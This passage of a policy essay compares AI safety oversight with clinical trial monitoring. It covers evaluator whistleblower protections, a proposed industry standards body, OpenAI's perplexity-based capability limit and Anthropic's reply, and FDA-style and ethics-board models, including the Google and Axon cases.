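Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens everyone else. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the policy and the messages. METR still published a critical review later that month that reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

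But whoever is right, another employee who has noticed a flaw in a test may now wonder whether mentioning it to an evaluator could get them fired. If they kept quiet, the evaluator would never know what they had withheld. A DMC has less of this problem if its statisticians already hold all the data.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators, so this part of the law probably does not protect a researcher who reports the same concern to METR. A contract between the developer and the evaluator could provide some of the missing protection by naming subjects that staff may discuss freely and barring retaliation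 for discussing them. A right for the evaluator to question any employee would help more, because staff would not have to come forward on their own.

### A standards body and shared limits

Common rules would weaken developers' frequent argument that a company that stops alone will fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They would run it without government oversight.

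The closest clinical counterpart is ICH, but drug regulators help write and then apply ICH standards, whereas the three developers would be writing rules for themselves. The developers know the technology better than any regulator, and they could agree on a common test much faster than Congress could pass a bill. But they would also share an interest in standards that all of them could already meet. The body might be able to do little more than criticise or expel a member that broke the rules, and developers that never joined would face no penalty.

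On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limit over time, and nobody could pass it without first showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

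Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A capability limit would therefore be a floor, and no developer could train a model with a lower perplexity until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

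Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that a developer can measure during training, before anyone uses the model. A perplexity threshold could work like the exposure ceiling in a trial protocol, which applies before anyone falls ill.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could raise its model's perplexity by excluding text like the test's from the training data. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

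His objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure. Drug levels have a similar weakness. Two drugs at the same concentration can differ enormously in toxicity, so dose-escalation committees also look at symptoms. Developers could likewise combine perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities. Someone would still have to check the figures and decide whether the safeguards were adequate before the limit rose. If the developers did this themselves, they would be judging the case for going further when they all wanted to go further.

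### Boards modelled on medicine

Several writers have looked to drug regulation for a stronger check. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's methods to propose oversight of large AI models throughout their development. Developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough, whereas outsiders now usually have to prove that something is wrong. Industry fees would help pay for the regulator's work.

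Critics of the comparison point out that the FDA approves a drug for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer did not foresee. A regulator could test for a few severe dangers instead of approving every use, but it would need staff who understand the newest models, and the companies it regulates can pay those people far more. A long approval process would favour the largest developers, who can best afford to wait, and would delay useful products along with dangerous ones.

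Ethics committees offer another model, but existing ones were set up for a different purpose. Under US rules, institutional review boards should consider the risks to a study's participants but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. Training a language model may involve no participants, so a board might have nothing to review. Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021. Researchers who wanted certain AI grants received no money until a panel had reviewed the harm their projects might do to society. The panel had influence because its review came before the funding, but a company that pays for its own research faces no equivalent outside review.

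*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides a developer's choices into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it needs. A board might be part of the company or a separate body, and might advise on releases or have the power to block them. A DMC charter covers much the same questions. But the company usually makes these choices for an AI ethics board, and it can choose an advisory board with a small budget and still announce that it has an ethics board.

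Such boards had a poor record when Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees protested against one of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

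The Axon board had no binding power, and its advice alone did not stop the company. A board can resign only once, but the resignations had more effect than the advice, partly because members could explain their reasons in public, which DMC members usually cannot do.
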